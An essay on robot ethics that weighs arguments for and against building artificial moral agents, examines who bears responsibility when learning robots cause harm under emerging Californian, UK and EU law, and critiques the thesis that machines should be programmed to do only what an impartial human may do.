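If a robot met Semler's or Verschure's conditions, people could address their demands to the robot itself, and its makers' share of the responsibility might shrink, as a parent's does when a child grows up. But a robot with drives of its own might reject the norms it started with, so its makers could promise less about its conduct. Susan and Michael Anderson, who design ethical machines, see the lack of full agency as an advantage for this reason. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, they say they don't want machines that can act unethically, and they want the blame to stay with designers and builders.

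Kuipers's claim would be hard to defend if some jobs could not be done well without moral understanding. Whether such jobs exist is one of the main issues in the debate about building artificial moral agents.

### Is a safe robot enough?

In this debate, an artificial moral agent is a robot that reasons about moral matters without a person's input at the time. In Moor's terms, it is at least an explicit ethical agent, like the robot Kuipers sketches. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons supporters give for building such machines and reject them all.

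The most important reason for building moral robots is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers already know how to make dangerous machines safer. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. If supporters only want robots that don't hurt people, they should call them safe robots, because the word "moral" suggests to users that the machine may care about them.

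Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which safety is not enough. A robot can be safe, in that it won't push anyone into a river, without being willing to pull anyone out. A robot nurse without enough medicine for everyone has to put one patient's safety before another's. And a patient may refuse medicine that would do her good, so that her safety conflicts with her right to decide. Fossa gives a starker example of this last conflict, in which a gravely weakened patient with sound judgement decides to stop eating, but her robot safely continues to feed her.

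These cases show that good conduct includes more than safety, but not that the robot has to do the moral reasoning. A designer could foresee the patient's refusal and write a rule telling the robot to stop and call a nurse. In Poulsen and colleagues, Alejandro Rosas argues that care robots of the time could manage with rules like this, which specify what to do when certain facts hold. He expects the method to fail once robots move freely and have to understand any kind of situation, or when patients want to feel cared for as they would by a friend.

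The case for explicit moral reasoning depends on how many morally different situations a robot will meet and how well its designers can list them. Adam Poulsen's design combines the two approaches. His robotic wheelchair would let an impatient user take the controls, out of respect for her independence, but would lock her out if she was about to hit someone.

### Inevitability and complexity

Some supporters of artificial moral agents call them inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, homes and war zones. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but it only advises the operator. It doesn't need to reason about ethics, and neither does a therapy dog in a care home. People can choose which roles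 to give machines, so it isn't inevitable that machines will have moral ones.

Winfield, a roboticist who co-wrote the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, agrees. Fossa doesn't think Corti proves much, because a person completes the task. If a health service automated the whole job, including the decision to send an ambulance, it would have handed over the moral part too. Formosa and Ryan add that some jobs, such as emergency braking, leave no time to consult anyone. They accept that a toaster needs only to be safe, but claim that *some* machines should be artificial moral agents. The inevitability argument is little help in identifying which ones.

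A better argument, supporters say, is that designers cannot foresee everything a complicated robot will do in a new situation, so it needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the situations a robot works in. AlphaGo's designers couldn't predict its moves, but this endangered nobody because it could only play Go. Robbins later developed this idea as "envelopment". A dishwasher can be a simple machine because it works inside a closed box, whereas a humanoid robot washing up at a sink might hit someone.

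For a self-driving car, the box would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people to the more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and that an animal could still get in or a car could break down. Robotaxis now share ordinary streets with cyclists, so cities have in practice chosen a much looser restriction. But that doesn't show that reasoning about ethics makes an unpredictable robot safer. Winfield thinks all robots are somewhat unpredictable because the world is. He doesn't see moral machines as a special case in this respect, but he would make them pass tougher tests than other robots.

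### Trust and misuse

Supporters also hope that moral robots would win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process. They find it inconsistent to say that robots need morality because they are unpredictable and then expect people to trust them.

Their critics Formosa and Ryan concede that trust doesn't favour either side in general. A robot with moral principles might even be less trustworthy in some ways, for example if it deceived a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour would increase trust and notes that nobody had run the field trials that could show it. He would rather have robots that can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" People have followed a robot that had just led them in circles, so labelling a robot "moral"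 might also lead them to trust it more than they should.

A moral robot might refuse to help with wrongdoing, unlike the one in *Robot & Frank*. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that a machine could tell when to refuse. In one of their cases, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. In another, an older person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

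Formosa and Ryan reply that the car in the first case is a simple machine that follows a fixed rule and produces a terrible result. A car that could consider the woman's reasons might do better. They would usually have the robot fetch the wine, as a relative would. Erica Neely, writing with Poulsen and colleagues, says the right choice depends on the robot's job. A robot that merely extends its owner's reach should bring the wine, while one she has asked to look after her health should probably refuse, unless she is dying and comfort matters more.

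The cases support giving some care robots the ability to reason morally. Moral reasoning is a weaker defence against deliberate misuse, because people can tamper with it. Winfield and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code.

### Better reasoners and a better understanding of ethics

Some supporters even expect robots to reason about morality better than people do, since machines don't get tired or favour their relatives. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we can call a robot's moral reasoning better only if we know the standard of moral truth. They add that good judgement may need emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them.

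The objection about moral truth is too broad, because it would also rule out saying that one person judges better than another. Formosa and Ryan argue that a car with a split second to act might have time to weigh moral considerations when a driver could only react by instinct, and that this would be an improvement whatever view of moral truth one holds. They take the loss of skill more seriously and recommend caution about how much moral work people hand over, particularly in care. Winfield rejected the claim of superiority on the evidence available in 2019, when explicit ethical agents were laboratory prototypes. Today's language models can discuss a dilemma far more fully than those prototypes could, but that doesn't guarantee they will act well.

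The last reason for building moral machines is that doing so would teach people about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because human moral judgement depends on emotion, circumstance and evolution more than on the theories that programmers might use. Formosa and Ryan offer a counterexample, a program called MedEthEx that the Andersons trained on experts' judgements about patients who refuse treatment. It produced a principle that the Andersons say nobody had stated before. Roughly, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully the patient's own free choice if accepting it would cause the patient any harm or the loss of a great benefit. Learning about ethics is a respectable reason to do research, but it doesn't justify selling the robots.

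### The call for a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on commercialising robots that their makers claim can reason ethically, but would let academics continue to study them. Poulsen and seven colleagues disagree with one another about much else, but all think the research is worthwhile, so the two sides disagree less about research than the tone of their exchange suggests.

Winfield called the moratorium premature because commercial development had not begun. That argument is less convincing now that companies sell talking robots. Those that run on language models can give moral advice, even if nobody designed them to be moral agents.

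The moratorium fits this market poorly. It depends on what makers claim, so a company could escape it by deleting the word "ethical" from its advertisements and selling the same machine. If the worry is that customers will be misled, an advertising rule would address that more directly. And if a robot makes bad decisions about vulnerable people, it should be off the market whatever its maker calls it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins show that several popular reasons for building moral machines are poor, but the lack of a good reason to build something isn't enough to justify banning its sale.

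### Sharkey's case for keeping robots out

Amanda Sharkey, a robot ethicist, would instead restrict the jobs that robots do. She reviewed robots that their makers had described as ethical and found that each worked only in a narrow setting. The Andersons' medical robot, for instance, decided whether to keep reminding a patient to take her medicine and whether to report a refusal. Sharkey would call that a reminder system. Given such modest results, she sees some value in continuing to try to build ethical robots, but she thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that need moral competence.

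By Sharkey's test, such a situation is ambiguous, has no single correct answer and calls for an understanding of the people involved. Landing an aeroplane is difficult but doesn't meet the test. Serving drinks can, because the bartender has to judge who has had enough. Looking after children does all the time, because a carer must decide when to praise a child and when to stop her from doing something. She also rejects building a robot nanny to find out where it fails, because the children would bear the risk.

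Sharkey's doubt about future robots is partly based on biology. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's view that human morality grew out of mammals' attachment to their young. Robots have no offspring and no living body to care about. But this view explains how people became moral, and it doesn't rule out other ways of becoming moral. Sharkey acknowledges that she cannot prove that robots will continue to lack social understanding.

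She also wrote before today's language models, which can often identify why two children are quarrelling and suggest how to settle it. The gap she described has therefore narrowed, but it may not have closed for a robot in a noisy room, which must notice the quarrel, work out who started it and step in at the right moment without frightening anyone.

Sharkey's position is compatible with Kuipers's, since he too would exclude a robot that can't behave as its role requires, but she expects robots to be unfit for more roles than he does. The Andersons are much more hopeful about ethical machines, but they say in Poulsen and colleagues that machines should not act autonomously in areas where people have reached no consensus on the right conduct. Under that rule, a robot could still remind patients about their medicine, but it would have to leave much of a child's discipline to adults, because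 parents disagree about when a child deserves a scolding.

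## Who answers when a robot behaves badly?

Even a robot that does only suitable work will sometimes hurt somebody. If it isn't a moral agent, blaming it makes no sense, so people look for a person to hold responsible. With most products, they know who that is. If a candle burns a house down during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning robot is a harder case, because it may do something that neither its owner nor its manufacturer chose.

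### The responsibility gap

The candle is an example from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, *The responsibility gap*. Matthias argues that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. The user is then responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.

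Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that keeps adjusting how it walks. It starts to gallop because this makes its battery last longer, and while running around the flat it collides with a small child and injures him. The parents only switched on a toy, and no programmer told it to gallop. Matthias suggests that perhaps nobody can justly be called responsible, and he calls cases like this a responsibility gap.

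He doesn't think better engineering would close it. A machine that learns by trial and error has to be free to make errors. The lifts in an office tower, for example, may learn to wait at the 34th floor during a conference there, and must unlearn this a week later. Their makers may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but they can't predict from this whether the lifts will strand an executive for half an hour on a particular day. Programmers also can't inspect a neural network to see what it has learned. They can only test how it behaves, and if it goes on learning after the sale, the tests go out of date.

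The gap is therefore widest for robots that keep learning in people's homes. A maker that sells a robot only after its training has ended can at least test what it is selling.

### Blame for a kind of failure

Matthias concentrates on whether anyone could have predicted the machine's particular action, but blame usually requires less than that. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit is at fault when a tenant falls, even if he didn't know which tenant would fall or when. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. Developers know that their systems struggle when the world differs from the training data, and that automation changes how users behave, so they have a duty to anticipate and watch for such failures.

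The makers of the robot dog needed to foresee only that a robot free to change its gait might start moving faster, and that some homes have toddlers on the floor. They didn't need to foresee galloping specifically.

Martin Hilbert, who studies communication and computing at the University of California, Davis, compares a learning system to a die. The maker chooses how many sides the die has and how they are weighted, but not which number comes up. If five identical rolls would injure someone, the maker of an ordinary die can calculate before selling it that this will happen about once in every 1,300 sets of five rolls. Hilbert concludes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) that randomness moves the blame from the particular result to the design.

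Whether a failure was foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe it. It is always foreseeable that a robot might hurt somebody somehow, and if that were enough, every maker would be to blame for every injury. If we describe failures more narrowly, there will be some that no reasonable amount of care would have anticipated. Nobody is to blame for those, but the same is true of many accidents. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, and he accepts that society bears the cost. The remaining responsibility gap is smaller than he suggests, and consists of accidents that look like wrongdoing because a person who did the same thing would have been at fault.

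### Responsibility accepted in advance

People can also agree to answer for something they don't fully control, as dog owners do. Matthias comes close to this view when he writes that an operator who starts a machine according to its specification accepts responsibility for the consequences. He limits this to machines that behave as specified, but dog owners accept responsibility without any specification of how their dogs will behave.

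Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be made to answer for them. A city's chatbot that gives business advice is like a Pomeranian, whose owner corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. A self-driving system is like a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. Freely copied models that nobody controls are like foxes when the risk is low. Medieval people hunted down wolves, which were dangerous and had no owner.

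Accepting responsibility in this way is fair only if people know roughly what they are accepting and can afford it. A company that trained a robot and insured it meets both conditions, but a parent who bought a toy probably meets neither. California already requires driverless-car companies to show that they can pay damages, through insurance, their own funds or a bond, before they get a permit, according to the law firm Covington.

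This reply settles who must answer, but not who deserves blame. If a dog bites a visitor despite every precaution, its owner owes the visitor an apology and the cost of treatment, but it would be unfair to treat the owner as careless.

### Compensation without blame

Matthias deliberately discusses moral responsibility and liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains. Some schemes require even less proof. Hilbert notes that the US fund for vaccine injuries settles about 60% of the claims it pays without an official finding that a vaccine caused the injury.

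The law doesn't need to treat the robot as a person. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* cites Daniel Gervais and John Nay's point that courts regularly attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. A court could similarly attribute a robot's conduct to the company behind it.

Compensation covers the hospital bill, but it may not satisfy parents who want somebody to admit a mistake. If no one made a mistake, no legal rule can give them that admission.

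### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert's October 2026 article in PNAS offers a method for finding out who made which mistake. He starts from the fact that machine learning needs a goal, which people have to set. He then divides the human choices behind a system into five layers: objective, training, deployment, use and continuing care.

Matthias's robot dog makes a good test case if we add some details to his story.

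| Layer | Who chooses | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Developer | Rewarded long battery life, with no penalty for moving fast near people |
| Training | Developer | Tested the robot in empty rooms and left it free to change its gait after sale |
| Deployment | Seller | Marketed it to families without a speed limit or a warning |
| Use | Parents | Switched it on in the living room, as the instructions told them to |
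| Continuing care | Seller and parents | The seller ignored five complaints about galloping; the parents had never seen it gallop |

At each layer, Hilbert would ask whether a choice belonged to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility that party should bear.

Nobody chose the gallop, but the developer is responsible for choosing the reward and deciding to leave the gait unconstrained. The seller is responsible for choosing the customers and deciding to do nothing about the complaints. The parents chose to switch the robot on.

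All these choices helped cause the injury, including the parents' choice to switch the robot on. But the parents had no reason to expect it to gallop. The developer had good reason to expect that a robot rewarded only for saving its battery would find some unwelcome way to do it, and could easily have set a speed limit. The seller already knew about the problem from the complaints.

The developer and the seller should therefore share the responsibility, and the parents should bear little or none. Hilbert has no formula for dividing it. He would leave courts to compare fault as they usually do, or to hold each party liable for the whole amount if nobody can separate the parties' contributions. If the parents had removed a speed limiter to race the robot, they would bear much of the responsibility, though the seller would still have to explain the five complaints.

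Hilbert also claims that the chain of human intentions behind today's systems never breaks, and that it would break only if a machine replaced all the goals it had inherited from people. That is less reassuring than it sounds. The developer in this example is at fault because it skipped cheap precautions, and intentional choices alone would not show that. If it had tested the robot among toys and crawling babies, and the seller had limited its speed and answered every complaint, there would still be human choices at all five layers, but possibly no fault at any of them. The method is a good way to search for fault, but it can't guarantee that there is some to find. (Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits about social media algorithms and AI.)

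Hilbert acknowledges that it is hard to separate the contributions of several companies, that systems change after sale, that lawsuits take years, and that victims can't see inside the model. To address the last problem, he would have courts presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and leave the company to prove that it had taken enough care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more doubtful about existing law, concluding that nobody yet knows whether current liability rules are adequate, partly because harms are so difficult to trace to particular design choices.

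### California's notice of noncompliance

Traffic law had its own responsibility gap. When police in San Bruno saw an empty Waymo make an illegal U-turn in 2025, they could not ticket anyone, because California officers could issue a traffic citation only to a licensed person. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of the driving technology.

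The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure. After stopping a car, an officer may tell its remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it with the registration papers in the car or give it to a manufacturer's representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends the notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous.

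The department reviews the incident and decides what the company must put right. If the company can't correct the problem, or its cars keep breaking the rules, the department can restrict or suspend its permit. A company that forwards a notice late also puts its permit at risk.

The notice carries no fine, which disappointed some critics, according to Wheelfront, a motoring site. A DMV spokesperson explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that an ordinary citation goes on a driver's record and is meant to change how that person drives. Only the manufacturer can correct how a driverless car drives, so the state wants to know about the fault and have it repaired. That makes sense, since an ordinary traffic fine would mean little to a company owned by Alphabet, while losing access to certain roads would cost it business.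 It is odd, though, that the department relies on the accused company to pass on the notice.

The department can also act before a crash happens. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Kuipers's argument relies on this kind of exclusion, which the department could impose without deciding whether anyone deserved blame.

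### Who pays the victim?

A notice of noncompliance doesn't compensate someone injured by a robot, but another California law makes it harder for companies to avoid paying. Since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the law doesn't impose strict liability, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The maker of the robot dog couldn't argue that the dog caused the harm autonomously, but could still use most of Matthias's argument.

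The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance who will answer for a self-driving car. A company must become the car's "authorised self-driving entity" and answer to regulators, who can fine it, for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. Victims can claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

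The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so the robot dog's new gait wouldn't automatically free its maker from liability. They can also presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. But unless a member state decides otherwise, makers can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, so a narrow version of the responsibility gap could remain.

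The law on humanoid robots in American homes is much less settled. The Mondaq article on home robots, by a product liability lawyer, finds no coherent US regulatory framework for them. To claim that a design was defective, a family has to say what the design was, which is difficult if the robot's behaviour has changed since they bought it. They would need its decision logs and the exact version of the model running when the incident happened. Possible defendants include the company that built the body, the one that supplied the AI model, the one that combined them, and the owner who gave an ambiguous command.

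Insurance may not help much. A homeowner's policy might cover a visitor's injury, and the manufacturer's might cover bodily injury in general, but the manufacturer's policy was probably written without considering products whose behaviour changes after sale. The lawyer expects the first serious case to resemble early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot, with long disputes over company data and arguments that the user should have been supervising.

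### Whom do people blame?

People blame machines to some extent. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description. They rated, from 0 to 100, how wrong it would be for each one to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Each score was the average of these two ratings. Among the AI systems, the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, scored lowest, and a Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest, at about the level of a chimpanzee but below a corporation or an adult human.

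Experiments that describe a particular wrong give similar results. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, summarised by Ladak and colleagues, a human, a corporation or a robot decided to use a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. People blamed the robot, but less than they blamed the human or the corporation. Monroe and colleagues, including the psychologist Bertram Malle, compared five kinds of wrongdoer. People blamed an ordinary human and a cyborg the most, and their blame for an "advanced robot" was near the middle of the scale. Other research found that people were more willing to punish robots that looked more human, because they believed those robots had more capacity for thought and language.

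Tok, Powell and Guellaï reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (2026) and concluded that people treat machines as having "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. How much agency people attribute to a machine varies with how human it seems, the observer's age and culture, and the setting, such as a military one. Few of the studies measured perceived moral agency directly, because researchers had only recently developed a scale for it, so the review relies partly on indirect signs such as blame.

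These results don't show that the robots deserve blame, since people also curse at printers. The results would matter more if blaming the robot led people to excuse its maker. Ladak and colleagues see that danger in a chatbot or car that people regard much as they regard a corporation. But a rating of the robot alone can't show whether this happens, because a participant who gives the Tesla 50 out of 100 may still give the company 100.

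### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash and absorbs the force that would otherwise reach the passengers. Gujral (2026), in *Book Excerpt*, describes the typical victim as an operator who had little control over what went wrong.

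Suppose a home robot is carrying a hot pan past a child when it loses its grip. It hands over control to the person in California who takes over when it gets stuck, and one second later the pan falls and burns the child. The records will show that a human was in control at the time. Unless investigators ask what she could have seen and done in one second, she may look responsible for a failure that began before she took over.

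This can happen without companies planning it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how it can happen in office work. Automated decisions take little effort to produce, but checking one properly takes a person's attention. As the number of decisions grows, the reviewer remains formally responsible but loses the ability to examine them. Matthias had already noticed a related problem with a machine meant to diagnose lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Requiring an expert to check every result would give people somebody to hold responsible, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine.

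California's notice avoids one version of this problem because it goes to the manufacturer, even though the officer may speak to a remote operator first. Hilbert's method protects less well against it, because he accepts that a clear warning may shift responsibility from designers to users. That is sometimes fair, but a company can easily print "supervise at all times" on the box of a robot it sells to parents so they can leave the room. If a child then gets hurt, the warning shouldn't make the parents responsible for a danger that only the company could have removed.

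## Should a robot do what a good person would do in its place?

Whoever is responsible for a robot has to decide in advance how it should behave. The obvious method is to make the robot do what a good person would do in its position. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes copying human morality as a natural approach, because these machines are entering human society and will have to uphold human values. It also warns that people developed their moral theories for beings who understand right and wrong, so a theory may change when it is applied to a machine.

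In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, the philosophers Francis and Karhu (2023) state this idea precisely as the Reduction to Acts Thesis. People may program a machine to do a certain kind of act in a certain situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. A driver who would swerve to save her own brother is the wrong model because she is partial to him.

The thesis is attractive because it would save designers a great deal of work. They could adopt the answers people have reached over centuries of arguing about what they may do to one another. There is also an argument for it. The right choice seems to depend on the effects of the available choices, and a child hit by a car at 30 miles an hour is hurt just as badly whether a person or a machine is driving. If the effects are the same, the right choice should be the same too.

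Francis and Karhu think the thesis is false and that people may sometimes program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human to do.

### A toaster ought to toast bread

The argument from effects rests on the assumption that there is something a machine morally ought to do. Francis and Karhu reply that today's machines have no moral obligations, because they are not moral agents. People do say that machines "ought" to do things, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this made perfect sense. She suggested that a toaster ought to toast bread, and that one that doesn't is defective.

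But this "ought" has little to do with morality. In Thomson's sense, a robot weapon ought to fire when an authorised soldier sends it a legitimate instruction, even if the target is an innocent civilian. A human operator given the same instruction ought not to direct the weapon at the civilian.

The moral question is therefore about the programmer, who doesn't perform the act herself. Suppose she programs a car to brake sharply whenever it would otherwise hit a pedestrian. That situation may never arise, or it may arise several times. She has given the car a disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Francis and Karhu conclude that programming a machine is morally more like acquiring a habit than performing an act, and they look for cases where a good habit would produce a bad act.

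### When other people know what the robot will do

One such case is a police department that, fifty years from now, replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. It programs them to respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which would kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers, and it announces this publicly. Potential kidnappers know they would almost certainly die, so very probably nobody takes hostages. Francis and Karhu think it may well be permissible to program the robots this way. Yet if someone took hostages anyway, it would seem wrong for an officer to order a robot to kill everyone in the building.

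Francis and Karhu take the underlying idea from Derek Parfit, who argued that when other people can see our dispositions, we can benefit from being disposed to act against our own interests. The most extreme example is a machine that destroys the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons at its owner's country. They think building it would almost certainly be permissible if rival states were certain to behave rationally and nothing could go wrong.

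No real police department could meet those conditions. A kidnapper may be drunk, or may never have heard about the robots, and a robot may mistake a family quarrel for a kidnapping. The hostages would then die for the sake of a deterrent that had already failed. The example refutes a thesis about every possible case but gives very little support to building such robots.

The same reasoning can make a robot's permissions narrower than a person's, as Francis and Karhu mention in a footnote. A pharmacist threatened with a knife may hand over the opioids. But if thieves knew that a pharmacy robot would open the cabinet when threatened, they would commit more robberies, so its owner would have a good reason to program it to refuse.

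### Rare situations and large fleets

Most people think that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of killing one innocent person and using the organs to save five others. Philosophers call a rule against such acts a constraint. Deontologists accept constraints, while consequentialists judge acts by their results alone.

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that moral constraints may not bind robots. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0* in The Philosophers' Magazine, they reason that robots are not really moral agents, so an ethics for robots ought to be consequentialist. They add that people may still not be permitted to create such robots, because their creators are moral agents.

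A designer might escape this difficulty if the situation were rare enough. Francis and Karhu report the suggestion that it might be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. If so, a designer could program a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, as long as the machine had only a 0.01% chance of ever facing that choice.

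This works only if the reason not to kill shrinks faster than the probability *p* does. Suppose instead that it shrinks in proportion to *p*, and so does the reason to cure a billion headaches. Let *C* be the strength of the reason not to kill and *B* the strength of the reason to cure the headaches, with *C* greater than *B*. Then *pC* is greater than *pB* however small *p* is, so the killing never becomes permissible. Francis and Karhu would find it surprising if the reason not to kill shrank faster than *p*, since nobody supposes that reasons to help people do.

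They also point out that manufacturers rarely build just one vehicle. If each car has a 0.01% chance of meeting the situation, it has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding it. The chance that *n* cars all avoid it is 0.9999 to the power of *n*, assuming the cars' chances are independent.

| Cars sold | Chance that no car meets the situation | Chance that at least one does | Average number of cars that do |
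|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0045% | 99.9955% | 10 |

A company that sells 100,000 cars is therefore deciding what roughly ten of them will do, so it can't excuse a ruthless rule by saying that the rule will probably never apply.

A defender of Talbot and his colleagues could reply that constraints protect individuals, and that each individual's risk may still be tiny. If ten people in ten million will die, each person's risk is one in a million. On this view, each person's chance of dying when the company chooses the rule matters more than whether somebody will die. Francis and Karhu's other main argument also depends on those chances.

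### The medical robot

Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious in hospital with the same rare disease. Their blood types are A, B and AB. The disease is about to enter one of three equally likely stages, A, B or AB, and the stage will be the same in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A robot can give a drug to all three patients or to none of them. The drug saves the two who would have died, but kills the one who would have lived.

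| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

Each name appears twice in the middle column and once in the last, so the drug reduces every patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

Suppose a doctor is directing the robot and knows that the disease has reached the A stage. If she gives the drug, she knowingly kills Ali, who would have been fine without it, to save Bianca and Annabelle. Francis and Karhu expect most people to balk at that. If she doesn't know the stage and has to decide at once, giving the drug seems permissible because it halves each patient's risk.

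Now suppose the disease has not yet progressed, and a programmer must decide irreversibly whether the robot will give the drug once the disease progresses. The stage will be known by then, but she doesn't know it now, so she has the same reason to choose the drug as the doctor who had to guess. If she may choose it, she may program the robot to do exactly what the well-informed doctor may not do, and the thesis is false.

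One objection is that the programmer should refuse to give the drug even without knowing the stage, because she knows she would refuse if she knew it, whichever stage it was. Francis and Karhu reply with an example about aspirin. Most people would rather prevent one death than any number of headaches. But delivering millions of aspirin tablets puts more traffic on the roads, which is bound to kill a few people. By the objector's reasoning, the deliveries should stop, but hardly anyone believes they should.

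They also argue directly for giving the drug. In their example, a doctor who doesn't know the stage has three separate drugs, one for each patient. Ali's drug cuts his risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. A surgeon would be right to operate on an unconscious man if cancer had a 2/3 chance of killing him and the operation only a 1/3 chance, so the doctor may give Ali his drug. The same goes for Bianca's and Annabelle's drugs. Giving all three has the same result as giving the single drug to everyone.

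Three acceptable risks need not add up to something unacceptable, even though one patient is now certain to die from the treatment. A surgeon who performs enough risky operations will also eventually kill somebody, and she should still operate on people whose chances surgery greatly improves.

The argument seems sound for Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, but designers can't apply it everywhere. A machine that occasionally killed a healthy person and used the organs to save several others might be in everyone's interest beforehand, but most people would find it abhorrent. Francis and Karhu claim only that a prior benefit to everyone provides *some* justification. The three patients also face equal risks, which is unusual. A man who walks everywhere may bear more of the danger from driverless cars than their passengers do, and get less of the benefit.

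The human doctor who has to guess may give the drug too, so being a robot isn't what makes the difference in this case either. Programmers are often in the doctor's position because they have to decide before anyone knows who will gain and who will lose.

### Could someone stop the robot at the last moment?

The philosopher Johann Frick would hold the programmer to a stricter standard. He thinks people may adopt a procedure with several stages only if they could justify what happens at each stage to everyone at that time, even if a machine carries it out. His example is an automatic process that chooses ten of a hundred paraplegic children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Every child might have accepted those odds beforehand, but Frick thinks starting the process would be wrong, because nobody could justify the experiments to the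 ten children the lottery chose.

Francis and Karhu reply that the machine's behaviour is not the kind of thing that anyone can justify. People can justify building, programming and starting it, and after that no human action remains to assess. They also change the example so that pressing a button immediately kills ten randomly chosen children, and doctors later study their bodies. None of the children had objected to this use of their bodies. No identified child now waits to die for the others' benefit, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong. Frick's rule therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with the original process.

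That reply is harder to accept when somebody can still intervene. Suppose a nurse is standing beside the medical robot when it detects the A stage. She now knows that the drug will kill Ali, so it seems she should switch the robot off, even though the programmer was right to program it that way. But it would be irrational to program a robot to act in a way that one expects to override.

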